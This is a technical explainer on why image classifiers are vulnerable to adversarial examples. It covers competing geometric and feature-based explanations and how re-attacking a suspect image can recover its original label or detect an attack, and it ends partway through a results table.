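The formula also applies on the wrong side of the boundary. If a wrong class leads by 0.1 and the gradient is the same size, the adversarial example is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.026 from the boundary, and a defender who follows the gradient needs to move it only that far to cross back. Random noise needs a norm of about 10, or 6.6 grey levels per value, and half the time it pushes the image further into the wrong class.

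### How flat the boundary has to be

This assumes that the gradient stays the same as the image is perturbed. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved to what extent the comparison with noise still holds when the boundary is curved. They consider an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. With m = 1 this is noise in a random direction, and with m = d, the number of values in the image, it is an ordinary attack.

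Their measure of curvature uses balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the point and fits entirely on one side, and keep the smaller of the balls from the two sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. Let r be the ℓ2 distance to the boundary and r_S the distance within the random subspace. If

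κ · r ≤ (0.2 / ζ₂) · (m/d),

then, with high probability,

0.875 · √ζ₁ · √(d/m) ≤ r_S / r ≤ 1.45 · √ζ₂ · √(d/m).

The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the accepted risk of failure, but not on d. For a risk parameter of 0.05, they lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250.

For the image above, a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions makes the required perturbation about ten times larger. The condition then requires every ball to have a radius of at least 550 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction, ζ₂ rises to about 1,090 at the same risk, and the required radius is about 800 million times the distance. The theorem then guarantees only that the factor lies in a range from about 100 to over 18,000. So 388 is a good estimate of the factor for typical noise, but the theorem bounds the factor tightly only for subspaces of many dimensions.

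Fawzi and colleagues checked the rule on 1,000 images for each of four image networks by dividing the measured ratio by √(d/m), so a result of 1 would be a perfect match. When m was a hundredth of d, they got 1.04 for both ImageNet networks, 1.05 for a small network on MNIST and 1.10 for one on CIFAR-10. They infer from the match that the boundaries bend little near the data.

### Linearity and tilted boundaries

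None of this explains why trained networks have such large gradients compared with their margins. Szegedy and colleagues first suggested that adversarial inputs lie in rare pockets spread densely through image space, like the rational numbers among the reals, and pointed to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to linearity instead. If a score is linear with weights w, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of a, the change is εan, which grows with n although no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues expected networks to share this weakness because they use nearly linear units, which are easy to train.

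The best evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" that networks behave almost linearly is that FGSM works, since it takes one straight step as if the network were linear. On MNIST, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network one of 89.4%. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong labels was 97.6%.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score itself also grows with the number of inputs. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no less visible with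 fifty times as many inputs.

The objection holds for a classifier whose score grows in step with the image, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show why a deep network starts out differently. Standard initialisation gives a unit with d inputs random weights of typical size 1/√d, so its output has the same scale for any d. The sum of the absolute weights then grows like √d, and so does the effect of an ℓ∞ attack, while the scale of the score stays the same. They prove this for a wide class of architectures before training. In their experiments, the dependence on d persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and faded only under stronger regularisation, which here penalises large gradients. Gaining the last few points of accuracy also required much larger gradients.

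*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduces a tool that divides a straight line through image space into the exact segments on which the network is linear. The line from an image towards its FGSM example crossed significantly more segments than a line in a random direction, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The result rules out the idea that an image and its adversarial example share a single linear piece, but a function made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight if neighbouring pieces have similar gradients. The flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues inferred suggest that this is often the case.

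Tanay and Griffin also show that linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100 × 100 images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image to the classifier's boundary means turning the right half grey, which anyone can see, so these classes have no adversarial examples.

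The key factor in their account is the angle of the boundary. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary towards a direction in which the data barely varies changes few labels but brings the boundary closer to every image. In one of their examples, the variance is 1 along one axis and a millionth along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, so accuracy is almost unaffected. But the distance from a typical image to the boundary shrinks with the cosine of the angle, from 0.99 to 0.16 of its original value, which makes the boundary six times nearer. With linear classifiers, they found that weak regularisation produces such tilts and strong regularisation prevents them. The main limitation is that their mathematics covers only linear classifiers with two classes.

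### Boundaries that follow the data

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) extends the geometric idea to deep networks. Natural images occupy only a thin, low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. The paper proposes that training first pulls the boundary close to this surface and then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes on the right side of each training image. In this model, the nearest point with a wrong label lies a short way off the surface, where no natural images occur. This would also explain why the perturbation doesn't resemble the target class.

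They observed both phases in two- and three-dimensional toy problems. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. For real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. An attack restricted to directions along this surface needed a perturbation 3.6 to 6.2 times as large as the unrestricted attack did, while an attack restricted to directions off the surface needed one only 1% to 3% larger.

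These ratios are weaker support than they appear when compared with chance. A k-dimensional surface in an n-dimensional space contains only a small part of any direction. By Fawzi and colleagues' rule, restricting an attack to a random k-dimensional subspace should enlarge the perturbation by a factor of about √(n/k).

| Dataset | Dimensions of the image and of the surface | √(n/k), expected by chance | Length of the perturbation relative to its part along the surface | Size of the restricted attack relative to the free one |
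|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 and 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 and 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 and 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The last two columns nearly agree because they measure the same thing near a flat boundary. Adversarial perturbations avoid the surface more than random vectors do on CIFAR-10, but less on MNIST and ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues report the values expected by chance and suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can already classify its images. Their approximation of the surface is also crude. The average distance they report between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction is 7.88, about 26 times the size of a typical adversarial perturbation. The experiments fit the dimpled manifold model, but most of the effect would appear with any surface of so few dimensions.

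Perturbations along the surface open the loops of an 8 to make a 2, or reshape an aeroplane's wings into a bird's, whereas those off the surface look like faint noise.

### Patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes the weakness to the data. It defines a feature as a function of the image that correlates with the label, and calls the feature robust if the correlation survives the worst small perturbation and non-robust otherwise. Training only for accuracy doesn't favor robust features, so the network also learns patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice and attackers can easily reverse.

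In one experiment, they perturbed each training image until an existing network gave it a chosen wrong label, attached that label, and trained a new network only on these images, which look mislabelled to a person. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. When the wrong labels were random, the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. It still classified 33.4% correctly when every class received the label of the next class in the list, so that the visible content consistently misled the network. The perturbations must have carried information about the classes.

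But not every adversarial example depends on non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that fool one network but not other copies trained from different random starting weights. Training on these examples gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. Crawford and colleagues call such examples bugs, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) separately questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

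To find out how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget method much like BIM. They measured how much each perturbation changed the average output of four other copies of the network, then divided that change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation barely changed the other copies' average output. They also tested a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

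| ℓ∞ budget | Images still classified correctly, ordinary network | Successful attacks scoring below 0.05, ordinary network | The same, sharpness-aware network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Half of the successful attacks at the smallest budget hardly changed the other copies' outputs, but almost none did so at 8/255. The sharpness-aware network had far fewer bugs than the ordinary network, but changing its shared features took the same average ℓ2 perturbation, 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. This suggests that bugs and easily changed shared features are separate weaknesses. However, the score probably overstates the number of bugs because it uses softmax outputs, which hardly change until a confident network is close to its boundary. A perturbation that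 moves the other copies halfway to the boundary would therefore also score near 0.

This distinction matters for correction because minimum-norm attacks produce the smallest perturbations. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to examples built not to transfer, and 86% returned to their original label, compared with only 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. Both sets had a perturbation budget of 16/255, so the budget doesn't explain the difference.

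A newer account attributes adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one feature disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks with a middle layer narrow enough to force superposition. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because any change that altered the prediction also altered the true answer.

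They then inserted narrow layers into CIFAR-10 image classifiers and compared each attack's effect on the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In toy models, they found that changing superposition changes robustness, and changing robustness changes superposition. For ResNet-18, they report only that adversarial training changes superposition, so the more important effect, that of superposition on robustness, is left untested on a real image network.

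### The link to errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a more familiar failing. Image classifiers make mistakes when random noise covers the picture. Suppose the boundary is flat and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value causes an error with probability μ. The ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

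distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. On CIFAR-10, noise of that strength has a typical ℓ2 norm of 5.54, so errors in 1% of noisy copies imply an adversarial example more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies themselves.

Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. They also apply a theorem that holds for any network. Among all classifiers with a given error rate in noise, one with a flat boundary has the largest median distance from noisy images to the nearest error. A network can therefore increase this distance only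 if it makes fewer mistakes in noise or gets closer to the flat case, and the networks they tested were already close to it.

This argument is only a partial explanation because it doesn't explain where the errors in noise come from. It can also miss the nearest wrong class. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise at σ = 0.08 gave the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases, which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side.

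Some of the closeness may be unavoidable for any classifier. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, define a classifier's excess risk under attack as its error rate when an attacker may move each input by up to r, minus the lowest error rate possible without attacks. They prove that this excess risk is at most the sum of the excess error without attacks and the probability that an input lies within r of the boundary, and at least half that sum. In the worst case, some excess risk remains even for someone who knows the exact distribution of the data. Their proof covers two classes and assumes that the inputs fill the whole space. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already objected to earlier arguments of this kind because images do not fill the whole space.

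These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Initialisation can set the overall size of the gradients while the data and training determine their directions. A tilted boundary is one way a classifier can rely on a pattern that people overlook. Gorton and Lewis write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism. The best-supported claim, shared by several accounts, is that the boundary near typical images is flat enough for the dual-norm formula to predict its distance. The formula is less accurate for examples that exploit a blind spot of one network, since Crawford and colleagues found that the loss around such examples has sharp minima.

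### Small norms and visible changes

A perturbation with a small norm can still be noticeable. For a given change per value, the ℓ2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values, so the same norm allows larger changes per value in smaller images. An ℓ2 perturbation of 1.37, the median on the provably robust MNIST network above, is 12 grey levels per value if spread evenly over an MNIST digit, but less than one over a 224 × 224 colour image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore scale the permitted ℓp size with d^(1/p), which keeps the typical change per value constant.

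How visible a change is also depends on how it is distributed. Tanay and Griffin point out that changing one corner pixel by ε and changing every pixel by ε give the same ℓ∞ norm but don't look equally large. A change with a small ℓ0 norm, meaning that it alters few values, can still be easy to see. In the example with gradient entries of ±0.01, an attack that changes as few values as possible can shift the margin by at most 0.01 per value, and only by moving that value from one end of its range to the other. It needs to change at least 1,000 values, or 334 pixels if it changes all three colours in each. That is only 0.7% of the image, but those pixels take on extreme colours and would stand out as specks on a clear sky. The ℓ2 norm of this change is 31.6, twelve times that of the even change with the same effect on the margin.

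Texture can hide a change that would be plain on a smooth surface, because the eye is less sensitive to faint contrast where there is strong contrast already. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality, includes this effect. It compares small patches of two images by brightness, contrast and structure, and gives identical patches a score of 1. If a perturbation leaves a patch's average brightness alone and is unrelated to its pattern, the formula reduces to

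SSIM = (2v + 0.0009) / (2v + s² + 0.0009),

where v is the variance of the pixel values in the patch and s² is the variance of the perturbation. Take a perturbation with s = 0.03, or about eight grey levels. On a perfectly smooth patch, v is 0 and the score is 0.50. On a strongly textured patch with v = 0.04, such as grass or fur, the score is 0.99, although the perturbation has exactly the same norm in both places.

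The choice of norm also affects where the image changes. Shamir and colleagues explain that an ℓ∞ attack changes every pixel by the full budget, however small its gradient, so the perturbation looks like uniform noise over both the object and the background. An ℓ2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which concentrates the perturbation on the object and its edges, where there is more detail to hide it.

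Fawzi and colleagues use a photograph of a cauliflower to show how the attacker's freedom to choose a perturbation affects its visibility. Random noise strong enough to make a network label the cauliflower an artichoke is plainly visible, but a perturbation chosen from a random subspace of only ten dimensions is much less so. In another photograph, they hid the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, and the result looked the same as the original. These are the researchers' own judgements of sample pictures, not results from tests with observers.

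A perturbation can be larger than the minimum and still be hard to see. In the example with a margin of 10, the boundary is 1.7 grey levels away. An attacker who changes every value by four levels lowers the margin by 23.6, which puts the wrong class ahead by 13.6. On the textured patch, the SSIM score after that change is still above 0.99.

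## The case that closeness makes the error reversible

Detecting an attack doesn't reveal what label the input had before it. Morimoto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects tampering with a road sign. If the car ignores the sign, it may drive past a place where it should have stopped. If it stops whenever it detects tampering, it may halt in moving traffic because someone altered a speed limit sign. The car needs the sign's original label. Researchers call recovering that label "correction" or "rectification".

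Morimoto and colleagues recover the correct label by attacking the suspect image again. They treat every image that a detector flags as adversarial, so they can keep changing it until its label changes. This second attack needs no training and no preset strength. Other defences blur or compress the image, which requires a method suited to the type of data and some tuning for each task.

### Shrinking the smallest perturbation

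Suppose a clean image x has the label k, and δ* is the smallest perturbation that changes this label. By definition, every smaller perturbation leaves the label at k. Shortening δ* by any fraction μ, however small, therefore restores it:

label of x + (1 − μ)δ* = k, for 0 < μ ≤ 1.

The defender looks for the smallest perturbation δ′ that changes the label of x + δ*. Morimoto and colleagues argue that δ′ is approximately −μδ*, with μ barely above zero. This tiny step back along the attack's path returns the input to its original class.

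In the linear example, DeepFool moved the input by 4.08, from (3, 4) to (0.552, 0.736), where f = −0.4. The defender sees only this last point but can compute f and its gradient there. One linear step towards the boundary is

δ′ = (0.4/25) · (3, 4) = (0.048, 0.064).

The step back to the boundary is 0.08 long and ends at (0.6, 0.8), where the classes tie. Lengthening it by 2%, as DeepFool does, raises f to 0.008 and restores the original label. This second perturbation is a fiftieth as long as the first and points in exactly the opposite direction, although the defender knew neither the clean input nor the first perturbation.

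On a real network the direction is harder to find, but it doesn't have to be exact. If δ* is the smallest perturbation by the ℓ2 norm, every point less than ‖δ*‖ from x has the label k. These points form a ball around the clean image, and the adversarial example lies on its surface. From there, a short enough step in any direction less than 90° from the direction to the centre leads into the ball. A real attack ends slightly outside the ball, but if it overshoots by 2% of the radius, a straight line still hits the ball when it points within 79° of the centre, a cosine of at least about 0.2 with −δ*.

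This guarantee weakens if the attack crossed the boundary somewhere other than the point nearest the clean image. The ball around the clean image then ends before it reaches the adversarial example, and a third class may occupy some of the space in between.

### Using the gradient as a guide

The defender can't compute −δ* without the clean image, so the re-attack follows the gradient of the loss instead. Let w be the label that the classifier now gives the image, and pⱼ the softmax probability of class j. The gradient of the cross-entropy for w is

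the sum over all classes j other than w of pⱼ · (∇zⱼ − ∇z_w),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. Each term in brackets is the direction in which class j gains on w fastest. Raising the loss therefore pushes the image towards all the rival classes at once, and the more probable ones get more weight.

Suppose the wrong class has a logit of 5.0, the original class 4.9 and a third class 1.0. The original class then has 98% of the weight. If the third class has a logit of 4.5 instead, it has 40% of the weight, and the gradient points somewhere between the directions toward the original class and the third class.

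Morimoto and colleagues show that the gradient gives the direction of −δ* by assuming that the adversarial example is very close to the boundary with its original class, that every other class has a much lower logit, and that the model is linear. The problem then reduces to two classes with a flat boundary between them, as in the linear example.

An image deep in the wrong class violates the first condition. The gradient there may be a poor guide to a distant boundary, and a longer path is more likely to cross into another class. Even near the boundary, the re-attack may reach a third class first if that class has a high logit. Suppose the wrong class leads the original by 0.1 and a third class by 0.12, but the gap with the original closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance and the gap with the third class at a rate of 3. The original class is then 0.1 away and the third class only 0.04,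 although the original has the higher logit.

If the boundary curves sharply, the gradient at the adversarial example can differ from the direction that leads back to the original class. This problem is limited in the zone around a smooth boundary, where a result restated by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues keeps the gradient close to the one at the nearest boundary point. Closeness also makes the other two assumptions more plausible, because in a small enough neighbourhood a smooth boundary is almost flat and a class with a clearly lower score can't become the top prediction.

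Morimoto and colleagues found both kinds of failure in attacks that targeted the class the CIFAR-10 network ranked fifth. In one case, another class lay between the wrong class and the original, and the re-attack stopped in that class. In another, the image was close to the original class, but the re-attack moved it into a different one. They plotted these cases with t-SNE, which displays high-dimensional data in a plane but distorts distances, so the plots illustrate the failures but don't measure the actual positions of the regions.

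Targeted attacks make such failures more likely because they can push an image into a class that has little in common with its original class. Morimoto and colleagues still expect many of these images to return to their original class, reasoning that a class in such a high-dimensional space probably shares a boundary with many others.

### The re-attack step by step

A re-attack needs only the suspect image and the model. It proceeds as follows:

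1. Record the label w that the model gives the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for w with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the image in a direction that raises this loss, making w less likely.
4. Check the label. If it is still w, move further, recomputing the gradient if the chosen attack does so.
5. Return the first new label as the estimate of the original one.

No step uses the original class, so the re-attack is untargeted even if the first attack was targeted. The defender needs only the new label and can discard the changed image.

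Morimoto and colleagues tried three simple white-box attacks in this role. The FGSM version computes the gradient once and increases ε until the label changes. Its listed settings allow 1,000 increments of 0.001. In the linear example, each increment raises f by 0.007, so the label returns after 58 of them, at f = 0.006. The BIM and DeepFool versions take the same steps as the original attacks. (The loop conditions printed for FGSM and DeepFool don't stop at the first new label, but the text makes clear that this is the intention.)

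### How far the image has to move

Morimoto and colleagues re-attacked 1,000 adversarial examples for each combination of seven attacks and three datasets, using VGG-19 for ImageNet. Besides attacks described earlier, they used JSMA, a white-box attack that changes the most influential pixels one after another, and two black-box attacks, LocalSearch and HopSkipJump. LocalSearch changes a few pixels at a time, using the model's scores to choose them. HopSkipJump uses only the model's predicted labels and moves back towards the clean image by binary search.

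The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the attack and of the DeepFool re-attack. The cosine is between the re-attack and the reverse of the attack, so a value of 1 means that the defender's perturbation points in the opposite direction to the attacker's.

| First attack | CIFAR-10: attack | CIFAR-10: re-attack | CIFAR-10: cosine | ImageNet: attack | ImageNet: re-attack | ImageNet: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
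| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0032 | 0.367 | 1.184 | 0.0044 | 0.319 |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0005 | 0.585 | 0.235 | 0.0008 | 0.500 |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0030 | 0.778 | 0.145 | 0.0004 | 0.780 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.157 | 0.0003 | 0.978 | 0.154 | 0.0046 | 0.842 |
| JSMA | 0.724 | 0.0041 | 0.149 | 1.243 | 0.0009 | 0.029 |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0194 | 0.008 | 6.369 | 0.0014 | 0.001 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.468 | 0.0006 | 0.342 | 23.074 | 0.0001 | 0.011 |

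The Carlini–Wagner results on CIFAR-10 fit the theory best. The re-attack was about 500 times shorter than the attack and almost exactly opposite to it. The LocalSearch results fit worst, with re-attacks almost at right angles to the original perturbation. Their cosine on CIFAR-10 was 0.008, which is no better than chance, since two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 0.018. The re-attack left the wrong class by a different and much shorter route instead of undoing LocalSearch's change, but it still usually restored the original label. For such attacks, the argument about −μδ* explains little, and the case depends on the weaker claim that the re-attack only has to reach some point in the original class.

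The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to how far it pushes an example past the decision boundary. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's perturbations averaged 23.1, far above the minimum, yet a second perturbation of about 0.0001 was enough to change the label again. FGSM's examples were also close to the boundary, which suggests that the software raised ε until the label changed and then stopped.

The FGSM re-attack is less useful for measuring depth. On ImageNet, its average length was between 0.019 and 0.024 for all seven attacks, regardless of how deep their examples were when measured with DeepFool. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.00005 gives a perturbation of length 0.0194, and the same change matches the smallest averages on the other two datasets. The averages therefore seem to reflect the size of a single increment, which must have been much smaller than the listed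 0.001.

DeepFool's examples on MNIST are an exception to the general pattern. They needed an average re-attack perturbation of 0.317, more than a sixth of the original perturbation of 1.801. A few very deep examples may have raised this average, but the result shows that an attack designed to find a small perturbation doesn't always stop close to the boundary.

### From correction to detection

If adversarial examples lie closer to the boundary than clean images do, the length of the perturbation in a second attack can also help show whether an image is adversarial. Worzyk and Kramer tested this in *Properties of adv−1* (2018) by creating 1,000 adversarial examples with each of several attacks and then attacking them again with every method. They called the results "adv⁻¹", meaning adversarials of adversarials.

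Worzyk and Kramer found that on MNIST, attacking an adversarial example again with Carlini–Wagner, FGSM or JSMA changed it less on average than the same attack changed a clean image, except when BIM had made the adversarial example. Many of the re-attacked images also returned to their true class. The differences were similar on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and BIM was again the hardest case on ImageNet. They adapted only FGSM to search for the smallest successful perturbation and ran the other attacks with default settings, so BIM's examples may have been farther past the decision boundary. They compared 99% confidence intervals for the averages, which shows that the averages differ but not that a single threshold can separate individual adversarial images from clean ones.

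Worzyk and Kramer also proposed a complete defence for images in 2018. *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition* (Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer, 2020) describes this defence and adapts it to spoken commands. The defence first attacks the unknown input and uses the size of the change to decide whether the input was adversarial. If so, it pushes the input over the nearest decision boundary, towards what is probably the original class. The correction method of Morimoto and colleagues uses the same basic idea.

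The available attacks on speech were all targeted, so they couldn't be used to push a recording over whichever boundary was nearest. Worzyk and colleagues aimed the re-attack at each of ten possible words, ten times per word, and used a trained classifier to predict the original word. It was right about two times in three. Detection was much more accurate. A decision tree correctly identified 99.9% of adversarial recordings and 99.8% of clean ones, although it was trained on examples made with the same attacks.

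In *Detection by Attack*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) build another detector by adding adversarial examples to the image classifier's training data and then training a small network to do the detecting. These studies were experimental. In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) credit them with the idea and prove that it works for the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack in the limit of many iterations. They note that Worzyk and Kramer measure the second perturbation by the change in pixel values, whereas Zhou and colleagues measure it by the change in softmax probabilities.

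### Where a successful attack comes to rest

Rottmann and colleagues consider networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of images into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, called polytopes, and its logits are linear on each piece. If x₀ is the clean image and k its label, the attack minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + a · max(mₖ(x), 0),

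where mₖ is the logit margin of class k and a is the price of leaving the label unchanged. This is the untargeted form of the Carlini–Wagner attack, with the confidence parameter set to 0.

Once the label is wrong, only the squared-distance term remains in the attack's objective, and minimizing it moves the image back towards x₀, so the attack can't converge inside the wrong region. If it converges inside the original region, it has failed. A successful attack that converges must therefore converge to a point x* on the boundary.

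At that point, the pull towards the clean image balances the push towards a wrong label. In the linear example, the two can balance only if a is at least 1.6, the threshold found earlier for the Carlini–Wagner constant.

Proving that the attack converges requires more conditions. The step sizes must shrink towards zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. This lets the attack move as far as necessary and still settle. The coefficient a must be large, and the gradients of the linear pieces that meet at x* must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Stationary points, where no small move lowers the objective to first order, are then isolated from one another, and an existing theorem on gradient methods completes the proof.

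A stationary point need not be the point of the boundary nearest to the clean image. Rottmann and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it is in practice, so their proof doesn't use the ball of correctly labelled points around that image. Detection only requires the attack to end near some part of the boundary.

### Why the second perturbation stays short

No attack runs forever, so the defender receives an image xₖ that is close to x* but not exactly there. Let ε be slightly larger than the distance between them. Rottmann and colleagues prove that a re-attack starting from xₖ never goes farther than 3ε from x*, under these conditions:

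- The first attack succeeded, and ε is so small that every linear piece within 3ε of x* also contains x*. This whole neighbourhood lies within the valid pixel range.
- The re-attack's penalty has a nonzero gradient on these pieces, and the decision boundary cuts through them and doesn't run along their edges. Rottmann and colleagues expect this to hold for almost any trained network.
- The re-attack uses a large enough penalty constant and small enough steps, and it stops as soon as it leaves the wrong class.

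Suppose the re-attack has reached a point x between 2ε and 3ε from x*. The squared-distance term in its objective pulls x towards xₖ, the re-attack's starting point. The directions from x to xₖ and from x to x* differ by at most 30°, because xₖ is within ε of x* and x is at least 2ε away from x*. The pull therefore also moves x closer to x*.

The penalty does the same. It is positive at x, where the wrong class still leads, and zero at x*. Since both points belong to the same linear piece, the penalty falls steadily along the line from x to x*. Both terms push the re-attack inwards whenever it enters the outer shell, and the limit on step size keeps it from jumping across the shell or overshooting x*. The published limit is 1/64 if the gradients on all the relevant pieces have the same length, and lower if the lengths differ.

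A point within 3ε of x* is at most 4ε from xₖ. Rottmann and colleagues choose ε to be less than twice the distance between xₖ and x*, and conclude that the second perturbation is at most eight times that distance. In the linear example, the attack stopped 0.08 past the boundary, so the bound is 0.64. A second perturbation of 0.08 is enough, but even 0.64 is far smaller than the first perturbation of 4.08.

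### Separating attacked images from clean ones

The last part of the proof compares adversarial images with clean ones. As the first attack runs longer, the adversarial image approaches the boundary, and the bound on the second perturbation shrinks to zero. A clean image's distance from the boundary does not change. If clean images follow a continuous distribution and the boundary has no volume, the probability that a clean image lies exactly on the boundary is zero.

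Rottmann and colleagues measure the separation by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image needs a shorter re-attack than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three attacked images need re-attacks of length 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3, and three clean images need attacks of length 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The attacked image needs the shorter one in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Guessing gives 50%. Under the theorem, the AUROC tends to 100% as the number of iterations in the first attack grows.

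The theorem doesn't specify how many iterations are enough, and at any finite number some clean images may lie as close to the boundary as the attacked ones. It does explain why an effective minimum-norm attack is easy to detect, or, as Rottmann and colleagues put it, why the attack's optimality "leaves a treacherous footprint in the attacked data". The more the attack shortens its perturbation, the closer the attacked image lies to the boundary.

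### Why two classes guarantee a return

With two classes, an image that leaves the wrong class can only enter the original one, so a re-attack that starts close enough to the boundary must restore the label. With more classes, the theorem still limits the length of the second perturbation but doesn't determine which class the image enters. It may enter a third class with a region close to x*.

An extra condition would prevent the second attack from ending in a third class. Suppose the original and wrong classes tie at x*, a third class trails them by 0.4, and this gap can shrink by at most 5 per unit of distance. The third class then can't take the lead within 0.08 of x*, so a re-attack confined to 3ε must return to the original class if ε is below about 0.027. If the third class trails by less, the first attack must end closer to the boundary for this guarantee to hold. The theorem doesn't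 include such a condition because detection requires only a short second perturbation. Rottmann and colleagues nevertheless saw most images return to their original class after untargeted attacks. Fewer returned after targeted attacks, which they found even easier to detect.

### Detection in experiments

To test the theorem under its own assumptions, Rottmann and colleagues used a problem with two inputs, in which each class forms a crescent in the plane. The network had eight hidden units, few enough to map its linear pieces and find x* on a fine grid. Whenever the first attack ended within ε of x*, the re-attack stayed within 3ε, even when the condition on the linear pieces failed. With up to 2,048 iterations of the first attack, the AUROC reached 100%.

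On CIFAR-10 they could no longer check the assumptions, but detection also improved as the first attack ran longer. They then ran Carlini–Wagner attacks with default settings and 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using an Inception network for ImageNet. For ℓ2, they compared 5,000 attacked and 5,000 clean images from CIFAR-10, and 500 of each from ImageNet. When both attacks minimised ℓ2, the AUROC was 99.13% on CIFAR-10 and 96.04% on ImageNet.

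The defender may not know which norm the attacker minimised, so they also tested every combination:

| Norm of the re-attack | CIFAR-10, first attack ℓ0 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, first attack ℓ0 | ImageNet, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 91.86% | 99.62% | 99.64% | 98.73% | 99.30% | 99.73% |
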